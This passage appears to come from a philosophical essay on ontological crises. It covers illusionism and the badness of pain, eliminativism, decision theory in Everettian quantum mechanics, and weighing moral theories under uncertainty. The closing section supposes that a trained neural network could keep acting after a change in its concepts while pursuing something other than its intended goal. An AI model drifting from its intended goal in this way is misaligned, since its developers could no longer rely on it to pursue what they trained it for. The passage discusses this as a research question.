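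Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, answers that illusionists reject one account of pain but accept that pain exists. He takes pain to be a complex reaction to harm that changes a creature's attention, emotions, motivation and behaviour. Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures, and biologists gave up the idea of a vital force without denying that organisms were alive. Frankish therefore sees illusionism as a revision, whereas Strawson thinks it eliminates consciousness and gives its name to something else.

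Whichever description is right, it leaves open how bad the remaining state is. The philosopher François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, addresses this question in *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019). He imagines Piotr, who wakes every night to an hour of the worst possible pain, can't move or speak, and forgets it by morning. This hour seems obviously bad, and bad because of how it feels. Kammerer then imagines a second Piotr with the same brain activity, the same judgment that everything is awful and the same desire for it to stop, but no phenomenal feeling. If illusionism is true, everyone who has ever been in pain was like the second Piotr.

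Kammerer gives illusionists three options. They can hold that only phenomenal states could have value, which would mean that nothing has value, since illusionists deny that such states exist. They can take the moderate position that phenomenal pain would be bad if it existed but that other things matter too. Or they can deny that a phenomenal feeling would make anything good or bad in itself.

On the moderate view, real pain is almost certainly less bad than people thought. Suppose a woman rates an hour of agony at −10 and the loss of a beautiful landscape at −5. If she changes the agony's rating to −4 and keeps the loss at −5, she should now accept the agony to save the landscape. Kammerer points out that someone who valued only experiences could instead shrink all her ratings in proportion. Experiences would then be less good and less bad than she had believed, but her preferences would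 stay the same.

Illusionists also need a reason to think that pain is bad at all. A realist about phenomenal qualities can say that people learn this through introspection, but illusionists think introspection is systematically wrong about these states. Kammerer suggests that empathy might provide the evidence, though people can also feel empathy for inanimate objects.

He thinks the most promising explanation of why pain is bad is that it involves a frustrated desire, since Piotr wants the pain to stop. A further difficulty is that unconscious pain may involve frustrated desires too. Doctors don't worry much about whatever pain signals remain in an anaesthetized patient's brain, but on this account they may have to worry more.

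A final character, Andrei, makes the desire account look less convincing. His brain and behaviour match Piotr's exactly, but he feels bliss. Few people would think his hour is as bad as Piotr's, even though the same desire is frustrated in both men. Kammerer suspects that the desire account seems plausible only because people imagine the desire itself as something felt.

An illusionist can reply that nobody, including illusionists, really stops believing in phenomenal feelings. People therefore imagine the second Piotr as lacking something they have, and would see no difference if they fully believed illusionism. Kammerer considers this the best defence of the view that feelings never mattered. It's hard to test, though, because it implies that almost nobody can check.

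In 2019 Kammerer leaned towards the moderate option. By 2022 he thought that phenomenal consciousness probably has no significant role in ethics, and he defends that conclusion against the philosopher Leonard Dung in *Sentientism still under threat* (Kammerer, 2024). Frankish expects the change to be welcome. He thinks illusionism will make ethical decisions easier and extend people's concern to more creatures, presumably because researchers can study an animal's reactions but can't confirm that it has a private feeling.

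### Belief and desire

The desire account assumes that desires exist, but Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that they may not. He regarded everyday explanations of behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires as a theory, and a poor one, because it had barely improved since ancient Greece and explained almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how someone catches a ball. He expected neuroscience to replace it, as modern chemistry had replaced phlogiston theory. Patricia Churchland defended a similar programme in *Neurophilosophy* (1986).

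Philosophers have objected to eliminativism on the grounds that folk psychology predicts behaviour remarkably well. If a visitor says that he will be at the airport at three on Tuesday, he usually is, and no neuroscientist could have forecast it from his brain. Daniel Dennett held that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour, which someone who looked only at individual particles would miss. Another objection is that eliminativists refute themselves, because anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs must believe it. Paul Churchland compared this to telling people who deny that a vital force exists that they must be dead if they are right. The success of everyday prediction seems the better objection, but it shows only that people have states that work roughly like desires, not that each desire is a separate item in the brain.

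Even if the Churchlands are right, people would still care about things. Brains would still contain states that make people seek some things and avoid others, and Patricia Churchland herself later traced moral values to the attachment of mammals to their young. But people's caring might not have the precise content that everyday psychology gives it. "She wants her neighbour to be happy" names one definite object, but a set of dispositions to visit him, smile at him and worry about him might fit several descriptions equally well.

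Arbital makes a similar point about utility functions, which people don't have either. Experiments can reveal circular preferences, in which someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. No utility function can represent all three preferences. Ignoring any one of them leaves a consistent ranking, but each choice puts a different drink at the top. Arbital's approach is still to look for a reasonably coherent version of what the person wants, rather than conclude that she wants nothing.

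Illusionism and eliminativism are also harder to accept together than separately. Illusionists' best explanation of why pain is bad is that it frustrates a desire. If eliminativists are right that there are no desires, illusionists would have to restate this explanation in terms of whatever brain states replace desires.

### Keeping, changing or dropping a value

Wei Dai recommended that people keep all their apparent values until they understand ontological crises better, because giving one up by mistake may be permanent. Someone who has lived long enough without a value may no longer see any reason to want it back, like the person in Yudkowsky's example who has lost interest in warmth. This is a good argument for delay, but it doesn't show that the values are correct. Kammerer thinks it would be strange if a radical change in people's picture of the mind left all their values unchanged.

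People can also treat a value as a useful fiction. Richard Joyce, who thinks moral claims are false, proposed in 2001 that people might keep morality as a kind of make-believe because it helps them resist temptation. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay suggested that a former believer could do what God would want if he existed. Yudkowsky's rescue requires no pretending, because the heat really is there. A fiction may also leave new cases unresolved, such as what an imaginary God would want for people who can be copied.

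In *Don’t Stop Believing (Hold onto That Warm Fuzzy Feeling)*, Elliott and Isserow argue that, given plausible assumptions about what people want, an ordinary person who could learn whether moral nihilism is true probably should not find out. Their argument has no bearing on whether nihilism is true.

Wei Dai took nihilism seriously because evolution put our everyday model of the world together haphazardly, so there may be no principled way to translate values out of it. But anyone who wants to drop one value and keep the others needs a reason that doesn't apply to all of them, as absence from fundamental physics does. A better reason is that the value depended on a false belief, as valuing caloric did.

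Even that test can mislead. Arbital notes that the belief that God had created all souls equal helped to turn people against slavery, and few who reject the theology would give up the conclusion. It also considers the opposite worry, that most explicit moral theories are incoherent or evil, so preserving them would preserve much that is bad. One could try to choose between the policies by seeing where each leads and rejecting any horrifying result. Arbital objects that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future in which people cared so little for a glorious death in battle.

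## Valuing outcomes in Everettian quantum mechanics

In the Everettian interpretation of quantum mechanics, everyone constantly divides in a way similar to Parfit's imaginary patient, the two halves of whose brain wake up in two bodies. An agent that adopts this interpretation faces an unusual ontological crisis. The things it valued still exist, but in many versions, and its old goal doesn't specify how to weigh one version against another.

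Quantum mechanics describes a system by a state that can combine several possible results, each with a number called an amplitude. In the textbook account, a measurement has one result, and the Born rule says that the probability of each possible result is the square of its amplitude's size. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that the equation for unmeasured systems also applies to measuring devices and people. In his account, a measurement produces several branches, and in each one the device shows a definite result and an observer remembers it. Contact with air and light stops the branches from interfering with each other (decoherence), so each behaves like a separate world. Every possible result occurs in some branch, and the square of its amplitude's size is the branch's weight.

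An agent that used to maximize expected utility over single outcomes now has to choose between sets of branches. De Blanc's translation map φ would convert each set into a probability distribution over the old outcomes, and the agent could then average their utilities. But de Blanc finds φ by comparing how probable each sensor reading is in the two models, and the Everett model has no such probabilities until someone decides what the branch weights mean.

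### Two bets and the number of branches

Suppose a measurement produces two branches with weights 0.9 and 0.1. Bet A pays 10 units of utility in the first branch and nothing in the second. Bet B pays 20 in the second and nothing in the first. An agent choosing between them could average the payoffs by weight or treat all branches equally. The last two rows of the table cover the case where a second measurement, with nine possible results, happens in only one of the branches and doesn't affect the payoffs.

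| How the agent averages | Bet A | Bet B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By squared amplitude | 9 | 2 |
| By counting branches | 5 | 10 |
| By counting, after the first branch splits into nine | 9 | 2 |
| By counting, after the second branch splits into nine | 1 | 18 |

A branch counter therefore prefers B, but switches to A if an irrelevant measurement splits the first branch. The switch seems absurd but isn't inconsistent, since someone might care how many of her successors win a prize. Greaves (2003) grants in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* that caring about this is not obviously unreasonable.

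The more serious problem is that there is no definite number of branches to count, and Greaves gives three reasons for this. First, decoherence defines branches only approximately, and a slightly different way of dividing the state can change their number enormously while hardly affecting the total weight of each result. Second, there is no correct answer to how finely to divide the state. Third, many of the interactions that cause branching depend on position, which varies continuously.

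Saunders (2022), in *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics*, adds that counting branches leaves out almost everything about the state. Suppose a device measures whether a particle's spin is up or down. Nobody can align the device perfectly, so both results always have some amplitude, and the ratio of branches is the same whether the weight of "down" is a half or a billionth. The "down" branches disappear only if their weight is exactly zero.

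Counting also makes the probability of a result depend on later events. Saunders repeats an example from the philosopher David Wallace, in which "up" and "down" each start with one branch and so have probability 1/2. A second two-way measurement in the "up" branch gives "up" two of the three branches, which raises its probability to 2/3. *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) concludes that simple counting isn't a coherent probability rule. Dividing probability equally among the results of each measurement would avoid this, since the two "up" branches would get 1/4 each, but this rule still ignores the amplitudes.

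*Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) instead argues that the failure of branch counting refutes Everett's theory, because equal weights are the only ones that make sense if all branches are real. This argument works only if no other rule is acceptable.

### The Deutsch-Wallace theorem

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch, in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, claimed to prove that a rational agent who accepts the rest of quantum theory will decide as if the Born rule were true. Wallace then made the hidden assumptions explicit. In Greaves's summary, there are three kinds:

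- **Ordinary decision theory, applied to branches.** For example, preferences must be transitive, and an option that is at least as good in every branch must be at least as good overall. The second requirement is called Dominance.
- **Physicality.** Two mathematical descriptions of the same physical situation must have the same value.
- **Measurement Neutrality.** If two devices measure the same quantity on the same state with the same payoffs, the agent doesn't care which one is used.

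The proof can be followed using the two bets.

1. Start with two branches of equal weight and a prize in one of them. Moving the prize to the other branch should make no difference. One way to see this, which Wallace used in a later proof, is to erase the record of the result. Both bets then leave the same physical state, with half the weight where someone has a prize and half where nobody does. Each branch must therefore count for 1/2.
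2. By the same reasoning, each of ten equally weighted branches counts for 1/10.
3. Now return to the weights 0.9 and 0.1. Connect the particle to a second system so that the device has ten equally weighted results, nine of which indicate the first outcome. By step 2, bet A is worth 9 and bet B is worth 2.
4. A simpler device could measure the same quantity directly and produce only two branches. By Measurement Neutrality, the bets are still worth 9 and 2.
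5. The same method works for any weights that are fractions, and an extension of it covers the rest.

Someone who counts branches can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, because the two devices produce different numbers of branches. Greaves therefore thinks Measurement Neutrality begs the question against branch counting, which fails only because the number of branches is undefined.

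Barnum, Caves and colleagues objected in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (1999) that Deutsch had relied on hidden assumptions about probability. Greaves replies that the hidden assumptions were Physicality and Measurement Neutrality, neither of which directly mentions probability. Even so, these assumptions could be as disputable as Deutsch's conclusion.

Wallace later weakened the assumptions. His *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* (2005) gave a simpler proof, and his *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009) gave a fully rigorous one. An important axiom in the later work is Branching Indifference, under which an agent is indifferent to a split that leaves every successor's reward unchanged. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) quotes his two reasons for it. The first is that an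 agent doesn't care about branching in itself, which a branch counter would deny. The second, more persuasive reason is that branching happens constantly and nobody can control it, so nobody could act on a preference about it.

The second part of *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) questions whether rationality requires these axioms. The Born rule is also hard to defend by its results, because every strategy leaves some successors badly off. Claiming that the Born rule leaves fewer of them badly off already requires a way to measure quantities of branches.

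### Caring about branches without being uncertain

Decision theory is usually about uncertainty, and it's unclear what an agent who knows that every result will occur could be uncertain about. Wallace's *Everettian Rationality* (2003) lists as a premise that one can regard branching as uncertain, at least subjectively. Greaves rejects this. If Alice is about to measure a spin, she knows that one successor will see "up" and another will see "down", and no further fact is hidden from her. Her successors may be uncertain which branch they are in until they look at the device, but Alice isn't in that position before the measurement.

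Greaves proposes that the numbers in the theorem measure how much an agent cares about each branch. She calls this a caring measure. Suppose Alice can sign a form that gives her "down" successor chocolate and makes her "up" successor eat olives, which she hates. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. With utilities of 1 for chocolate, −1 for olives and 0 for nothing, she should sign if she cares more about the "down" successor. On Greaves's view, she should sign if "down" has a weight above 0.5.

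Greaves doesn't think anyone has proved that people must care about branches in proportion to their weight, but philosophers have no agreed justification for acting on ordinary probabilities either. She would accept the rule as close to a basic principle, since the number of branches is undefined and other systematic rules are very hard to construct. Her position resembles Yudkowsky's default for rescuing a value, with weight taking the role of probability.

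The philosopher David Albert raised a different difficulty, which Kent endorses in *One world versus many* (2009). Showing that it's rational to act as though the world were a certain way doesn't show that the world is that way. Physicists believe quantum mechanics because of the frequencies they observe, but in Everett's theory every possible sequence of results is seen by some observers. Greaves replies that a caring measure could also guide belief. If Alice bets according to the measure and then revises her beliefs by anything but the standard probability rule, someone can offer her a series of bets that together lose money in every branch. Greaves calls this link between the measure and belief a conjecture, and admits that the argument doesn't apply to someone who never revises her belief in the theory.

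The axioms for many worlds generalize those Leonard Savage devised for decisions in a single uncertain world. Kent also doubts that they can succeed, since Savage's axioms may not fully describe rational behaviour even in one world. Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011), in *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland*, reply that Kent's worries about probability also apply to theories with one world. If they are right, these worries don't put Everett's theory at a disadvantage, but the justification is still missing.

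Wallace's 2009 paper also responds to proposed counterexamples by identifying the premise each one violates. According to a revised version of *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), these counterexamples include Albert's "fatness measure". Under this rule, people care more about branches where they are fatter because there is more of them there. Few people would adopt the rule, but it shows that caring about one's successors doesn't by itself determine how to weigh them.

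### Preferences about the whole set of branches

Price (2008) argues in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that an agent can care about anything real. If all branches are real, the agent can have preferences about the whole set, and wanting to maximize a weighted sum is only one such preference.

In his example, a shark bites off his right leg, and surgeons offer to replace it with a reversed copy of his left. He accepts the small risk that something will go wrong. Then he learns that they will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up without legs. This makes him much less willing, and learning that the copy will be in a branch with very low weight doesn't reassure him. In a single world, he could ignore an unlikely victim because the victim probably wouldn't exist, but in Everett's theory the victim exists whatever the branch's weight.

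Price also compares branches to children who share an inheritance. A parent might prefer to leave $1,000 to each of seven children rather than $1,100 to six and $1,000 to the seventh, because the second division is unfair. This preference differs from an ordinary dislike of risk. Someone who prefers a certain $800 to a 0.9 chance of $1,000 can still satisfy the theorem, because the last $200 may be worth little to her. But the unequal inheritance leaves six children better off and none worse off, so no utility function that values each child's money separately and always ranks more money higher can rank it below the equal one. Applied to branches, the parent's preference violates Dominance.

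Greaves answered that, unlike the children, the recipients in Everett's theory are all the agent's future selves. Price replied that ordinary decision theory concerns whatever the person choosing cares about now, whether or not it will happen to her. Another of Wallace's axioms, Diachronic Consistency, may offer a better reply to Price, but only if each of the agent's successors cares just about his own branch. The axiom requires an agent's present preferences to agree with those of her successors. Six of the seven successors would then gladly take the extra $100 and the seventh would lose nothing, so an agent who refuses it in advance disagrees with them. Successors who still valued equality across branches would also refuse the money.

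Price's preferences can be consistent, but some would be hard to live by. He suggests, for example, that we avoid pushing any successor below some minimum for the sake of modest gains to others. But when someone crosses the road to buy a coffee, a bus hits a few of their successors in branches of tiny weight, and when they make coffee at home instead, a few are burned. The principle would rule out both choices unless harms in low-weight branches matter less, and Price says nobody has justified that assumption. He accepts that his alternatives fall well short of a complete policy.

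### Counting equal amounts, and finding oneself in a branch

Saunders has tried to save branch counting by dividing the state into branches of equal amplitude and comparing how many contain each result. If each of these branches has a weight of 0.001, the original example has 900 with the first result and 100 with the second, so bet A is worth 9 and bet B is worth 2. An irrelevant measurement doesn't change this, because it divides a branch's weight without adding to it. The weight chosen for the equal branches also makes little difference, as long as it's small, because only the ratio between the two numbers matters.

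Saunders took the method from Ludwig Boltzmann, who calculated the entropy of a gas by dividing its possible states into cells of equal volume and counting the cells. Squared amplitudes appear because the weights of separate branches add like the squares of the sides in Pythagoras's theorem.

One can object that this assumes the answer, since Saunders chose units of equal amplitude and then treated them as equally probable. He replies that amplitude determines the structure of the branches, unlike the number of four-leaf clovers in each. He also thinks that his account explains the observed frequencies, since they occur in the great majority of equal-amplitude branches, and that betting rules can't explain them. But he accepts that something like Deutsch's symmetry argument is still needed to justify treating these branches equally. Price could add that harming one successor doesn't become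 acceptable just because others are more numerous.

In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll (2014) consider the successors who have not yet looked at the device. They derive the Born rule from the principle that someone's beliefs about where she is shouldn't depend on what happens in unconnected parts of the universe. Branch counting violates this principle if a distant measurement can change the number of branches. Their argument concerns what a successor should believe after the split. Applying it to Alice's choice before the split requires a further principle, such as that she should now choose the policy her uncertain successors would follow.

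### Which preferences carry over

Alice keeps her preferences about what happens within a branch when her theory changes. She still prefers chocolate to olives, and she can still compare options that have the same result in every branch. When branches have equal weight, symmetry is enough to compare options whose results differ between branches, and even someone who values options by counting branches would reach the same answer.

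When branches have unequal weights, an agent's old utility function doesn't determine how she should trade a gain in one branch against a loss in another. She has to add a principle, such as Measurement Neutrality, Branching Indifference or Greaves's direct acceptance of the weights. The physics supplies the weights, but it doesn't follow that she should care about branches in proportion to them. If she does, she can go on making the same choices as someone who believes the textbook account, which is convenient if she is also unsure which of the two ontologies is correct.

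The reasons for those choices may no longer hold once someone accepts Everett's theory. Before accepting it, a patient could agree to a risky operation because the version of him who lost both legs would probably never exist. Weighting outcomes by squared amplitude lets him make the same choice afterwards, but he has to justify it knowing that one of his successors will wake up without legs.

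## Choosing when it is uncertain which ontology is correct

The patient with the risky operation may think that Everett's theory and the textbook account are equally likely to be right, and he has to decide before physicists settle the matter. De Blanc expected artificial agents to be in the same position. In practice, he thought, an agent would spread its belief over many ontologies and have a translated utility function for each one. It could then choose the action a with the highest expected utility,

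p₁E₁[U₁ | a] + p₂E₂[U₂ | a] + …,

where p₁ is the probability that the first ontology is correct, U₁ is the utility function for that ontology, and E₁ is the average over the outcomes that ontology predicts.

This sum makes sense only if one unit of U₁ represents the same amount of value as one unit of U₂, and neither function contains that information. A utility function represents preferences, including preferences among gambles, and multiplying all its numbers by 1,000 leaves every preference unchanged. An agent certain of the first ontology would therefore act the same with U₁ as with 1,000 × U₁, but an unsure agent might not, because the larger numbers could outweigh U₂ in the sum.

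De Blanc's translation avoids the problem when it works, because every translated function is an average of the same original utilities. For the temperature agent, success is worth 1 whether the room consists of classical atoms or quantum fields. But the original goal may not determine how to count things in a new ontology, and different ontologies may suggest different ways of counting.

### Two answers about a chicken

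Suppose an agent wants to prevent suffering and assigns a 50% probability to each of two theories of mind. A chicken's pain matters as much as a human's on the first theory, but only one hundredth as much on the second. The agent can protect either one human or ten chickens from the same kind of pain.

If a human's pain has a value of 1 on both theories, a chicken's is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505 on average. If a chicken's pain has a value of 1 on both theories, a human's is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5 on average. A chicken's pain is then worth 1/50.5, or about 0.02, of a human's.

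| Fixed unit | One human | Ten chickens | Whom to protect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A human's pain | 1 | 5.05 | The chickens |
| A chicken's pain | 50.5 | 10 | The human |

The probabilities and the theories are the same in both rows. Changing the unit multiplies the second theory's numbers by 100 and leaves the first theory's unchanged. Someone who was sure of either theory would make the same choice with either unit.

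Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, discusses this reversal in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. The title refers to a puzzle in which one of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. Whichever envelope someone holds, the other seems worth 1.25 times as much on average, because it seems equally likely to contain double the money or half.

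Tomasik argues that the problem has a solution if the uncertainty is purely factual. Suppose the agent's goal is defined by how fast certain neurons fire, and it has measured this in humans but not in chickens. It then has one utility function and one unknown, the firing rate in chickens. The human rate is fixed, so 0.505 is the right answer. The problem has no such solution if the theories differ on what to count. He thinks people miss this because both theories are utilitarian and seem to differ only in a number. He finds the same reversal for someone who is unsure whether to count an Everettian branch by its weight or as a full world.

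Uncertainty about an ontology can be about facts or values, and often it is about both. An agent that doesn't know whether chickens have a particular brain structure is uncertain about a fact. If it also doesn't know whether that structure is what makes pain bad, it is uncertain about values too and has more than one utility function to combine.

### Fixing a unit by argument

There is a good case for using the human unit. People know how bad pain is from their own experience, and theories of mind are attempts to explain that experience. Learning how many neurons a headache involves doesn't usually make it matter less. If so, the two theories assign the same value to the human and differ only about the chicken. The chicken unit also fails if there is any chance that chickens feel nothing, because a human would then be worth infinitely many chickens.

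This argument is weaker when the human case is in dispute. Suppose one theory implies that an hour of a person's pain is twice as bad as the frustration of one of her wishes, and another implies that it is half as bad. If the theories are equally likely and pain is the unit, the frustrated wish is on average 1.25 times as bad as the pain. If the frustrated wish is the unit, the result is reversed, and the pain is on average 1.25 times as bad. Both are human experiences, so preferring the human unit doesn't determine which one to use.

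A shared unit can also let a very improbable theory determine what someone should do. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) describes someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism. Her remaining 0.0001% is on a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The obvious common unit is the value of saving a life. In that unit, the expected harm of a lie is 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁰⁰ = 10⁹⁴ lives, so she should let billions of people die rather than tell one. Like AIXI-atomic, she bases her choices on a possibility she considers almost certainly false.

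### Giving the theories equal influence

MacAskill and colleagues therefore look for scales on which equally probable theories have equal influence over decisions. The best-known candidate is range normalization, also called the zero-one rule, which assigns 1 to each theory's best option and 0 to its worst.

The rule's result depends on which possibilities the scale includes. In the chicken example, suppose the scale runs from all eleven individuals being in pain to none of them being in pain. On the first theory, protecting the chickens achieves 10/11 of the possible improvement and protecting the human 1/11. On the second, the chickens together count for 0.1 out of a total of 1.1, so protecting them achieves 1/11 and protecting the human 10/11. The two choices tie, which makes a chicken worth a tenth of a human. If the scale instead covers only the two available actions, the better action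 under each theory scores 1 and the other scores 0. The choices then tie for any number of chickens from 2 to 99.

Range normalization can also give too much weight to theories that divide actions into two classes. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer. She has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confidence in a view that forbids all lies. After normalization, the difference between a forbidden act and a permitted one equals the whole utilitarian range, or 20 billion lives. Her 1% confidence therefore gives the ban on lying a weight of 200 million lives, far more than her family, so under this method she should tell the truth. At 0.000001% confidence, the ban would still have a weight of 200 lives.

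MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to give each view the same variance, a measure of how widely values are spread around their average. Suppose the absolutist view forbids half of all possible actions. The gap between forbidden and permitted is two standard deviations (a standard deviation is the square root of the variance). If one standard deviation on the utilitarian view is 10 lives, a lie is as bad as the loss of 20 lives, or 0.2 after weighting by 1%. If Sophie's family has five members, she should lie to save them. But if the absolutist view forbids only one action in 10,000, the gap is about 100 standard deviations, or 1,000 lives, which is 10 after weighting. She should then tell the truth. The choice therefore depends on how one counts possible actions, including many that Sophie will never consider.

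The agent's choices can also form a cycle if it rescales separately for each decision. Suppose three equally probable theories rank three options as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. When only two options are available, rescaling makes the gap between them the same size on every theory, so the agent chooses the option that two of the three theories rank higher. It chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. MacAskill and colleagues prove that every method of this kind produces such cycles if it rescales for each decision. They would instead set the scale once, using a prior probability for each set of options the agent might face, although they accept that this would be hard to apply.

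Another objection is that some theories really do imply higher stakes than others. We owe fairness to people, and it's unclear why we should owe it to theories. MacAskill and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal influence bears on how theories actually compare. Tomasik adds that the zero-one rule probably implies that someone who is unsure whether anyone else's welfare matters should be selfish, since she can more easily improve her own life by a given fraction of its range than do the same for all animals.

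### Voting, bargaining and agreement

Voting avoids the need for a common scale. Each theory gets votes in proportion to its probability, and the agent does what the majority favours. But a theory with 51% of the votes decides every choice, even when the choice hardly matters on that theory and matters enormously on the other. Voting can also produce the cycle above.

Bargaining takes more account of how much each theory has to gain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others suggested treating moral theories as delegates to a parliament. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) makes this precise with a version of the Nash bargaining solution. In its simplest form, the solution is the option with the largest product of the theories' gains, each measured against having no agreement. As with Armstrong's sum of logarithms, the choice doesn't depend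 on the unit each theory uses.

Suppose the agent has a budget that could protect one human, ten chickens or any mixture, and spends a share x on the chickens. The result is worth 10x + (1 − x) on the first theory and 0.1x + (1 − x) on the second. If no agreement means that nobody gets anything, the product

(1 + 9x)(1 − 0.9x)

is largest at x = ½, so the agent divides the money equally. If no agreement means that all the money goes to humans, any spending on chickens is a loss on the second theory. There is no bargain to make, and the chickens get nothing. The method therefore replaces the choice of a unit with the choice of a default, which can be just as arbitrary.

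Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not settle whether bargaining is better than maximizing expected value on a suitable common scale. In an earlier version of their paper, they found bargaining somewhat less prone to domination by improbable theories, but tentatively judged maximizing expected value better overall. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* examines a version of bargaining in which each theory controls a share of the agent's resources equal to its probability. It leaves open whether this version can explain why finding out which theory is right is worthwhile, since a delegate already committed to one theory seems to have no reason to spend resources on such research.

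The agent could also act only when all its theories agree. It would then prefer protecting a human and a chicken to protecting the human alone. But the theories disagree about the one human and the ten chickens, and an agent that waits for agreement protects nobody, which is the worst outcome on both theories. Under a weaker rule, the agent avoids any option that is worse than some other option on every theory. This rules out doing nothing but doesn't determine whom to protect. Requiring every theory to agree also means that even an extremely improbable one can block an action.

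### Possibilities the agent has not thought of

All these methods start from a list of ontologies, and the correct one may not be on it. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't add it, because the probabilities of the known possibilities already sum to 1.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed "reverse Bayesianism" as a rule for this situation. When an agent discovers new possibilities, it reduces the probabilities of the old ones by the same factor, which keeps their ratios unchanged. Suppose a doctor thinks a fever is due to malaria with probability 0.6 or typhoid with probability 0.4. She then learns of a third disease and gives it a probability of 0.25. Malaria falls to 0.45 and typhoid to 0.30, which is still a ratio of three to two.

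In their model, a state of the world specifies what each available action would lead to. Two actions with two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises this to 3² = 9, adding five states to the old four. Discovering a third action instead gives 2³ = 8, because it splits each old state in two. An agent may also learn that an action can have a consequence it had thought impossible. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that mosquitoes that carried yellow fever were breeding in the bowls.

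Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences, one of which is that the agent ranks gambles over the old consequences as before, so the new utility function extends the old one. That assumption is reasonable for someone who learns about a new disease, but it assumes away the difficulty in an ontological crisis, where the old consequences may themselves need to be redefined. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) partly relax the model by allowing a discovery to rule out states that the agent had thought possible. The original rule also doesn't determine how probable the new possibilities are. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where an agent's first probabilities come from either.

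Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, a man's partner says she has to work late, and he sees her enter his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for him, which had never occurred to him.

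Invented numbers can illustrate why the ratio should change. Suppose he had given an affair a probability of 0.01 and an innocent friendship 0.99. The probability of a secret visit was 0.5 if there was an affair and 0.001 if there wasn't. The visit then makes an affair about five times as probable as friendship, since 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and 0.99 × 0.001 is about 0.001. Once he thinks of the party, he might raise the probability of a secret visit between friends to 0.05, which makes friendship about ten times as probable as an affair. Reverse Bayesianism would have kept the ratio at five to one in favour of an affair.

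Defenders of the rule can say that the man first becomes aware of the party, which does not change the ratio, and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson consider the second step unmotivated, because the man has received no further information. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples by separating the change in what an agent is aware of from how it then extends its beliefs to the new possibilities. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second.

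Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratios should stay the same when a new possibility has no bearing on the old ones, but a new ontology usually does. Their scientific example is special relativity, which changed physicists' confidence that the measured speed of light would depend on the observer's motion.

### Preparing for a conceptual discovery

An agent could reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this is always meaningful, because the agent would need some idea of the full set of possibilities to know what is left over. They mention a proposal by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin to base the probability on how often the agent's awareness has proved too limited in the past. This seems workable even if the agent can't describe what the probability is for. The agent also has to decide how much the unknown possibility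 matters. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect discoveries, and the extended theory assigns a utility to consequences that those people can't yet describe.

One reasonable precaution is to avoid actions that would be hard to undo. Suppose clearing a forest now is worth 10 units under the agent's present goal, and clearing it a year later is worth 9. With probability p, the agent will discover something in the forest during that year whose loss would be worth −30. Clearing the forest now is worth 10 − 30p on average. If the agent waits, it will clear the forest only if it makes no such discovery, so waiting is worth 9(1 − p) on average. Waiting is better if p is more than 1/21, or about 5%. If one in ten similar projects has led to a discovery this serious, the agent should wait.

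The weak point in this calculation is the −30, which expresses the value of an unknown thing in units of the present goal. This requires the same comparison between ontologies that caused the trouble with the chicken. An agent can prepare in ways that depend less on such a number. It can keep its old model and the examples that gave its goal meaning, so that it or its designers can reinterpret them later. It can also use part of its resources to find out what it may have missed. But keeping options open has drawbacks, and some options disappear during the delay, as when a patient needs surgery today and can't wait for a better theory of what matters in survival.

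## Whether ontological crises threaten AI built by deep learning

An agent can only take these precautions if it knows what its model and its goal are. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, which developers train by adjusting billions of numbers to improve the outputs. Developers don't write a utility function into the network. Any goals it has are tendencies to act in certain ways when certain internal patterns are active. Researchers disagree about whether such a system could have an ontological crisis.

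The case for concern is that these tendencies still depend on concepts. A network that steers towards diamonds needs an internal pattern that represents where diamonds are. What that pattern responds to may change if developers train the network further, or if the network reasons at length about its goals or learns new science. If the tendency still depends on the pattern after such a change, the network will keep acting but may pursue something other than diamonds.

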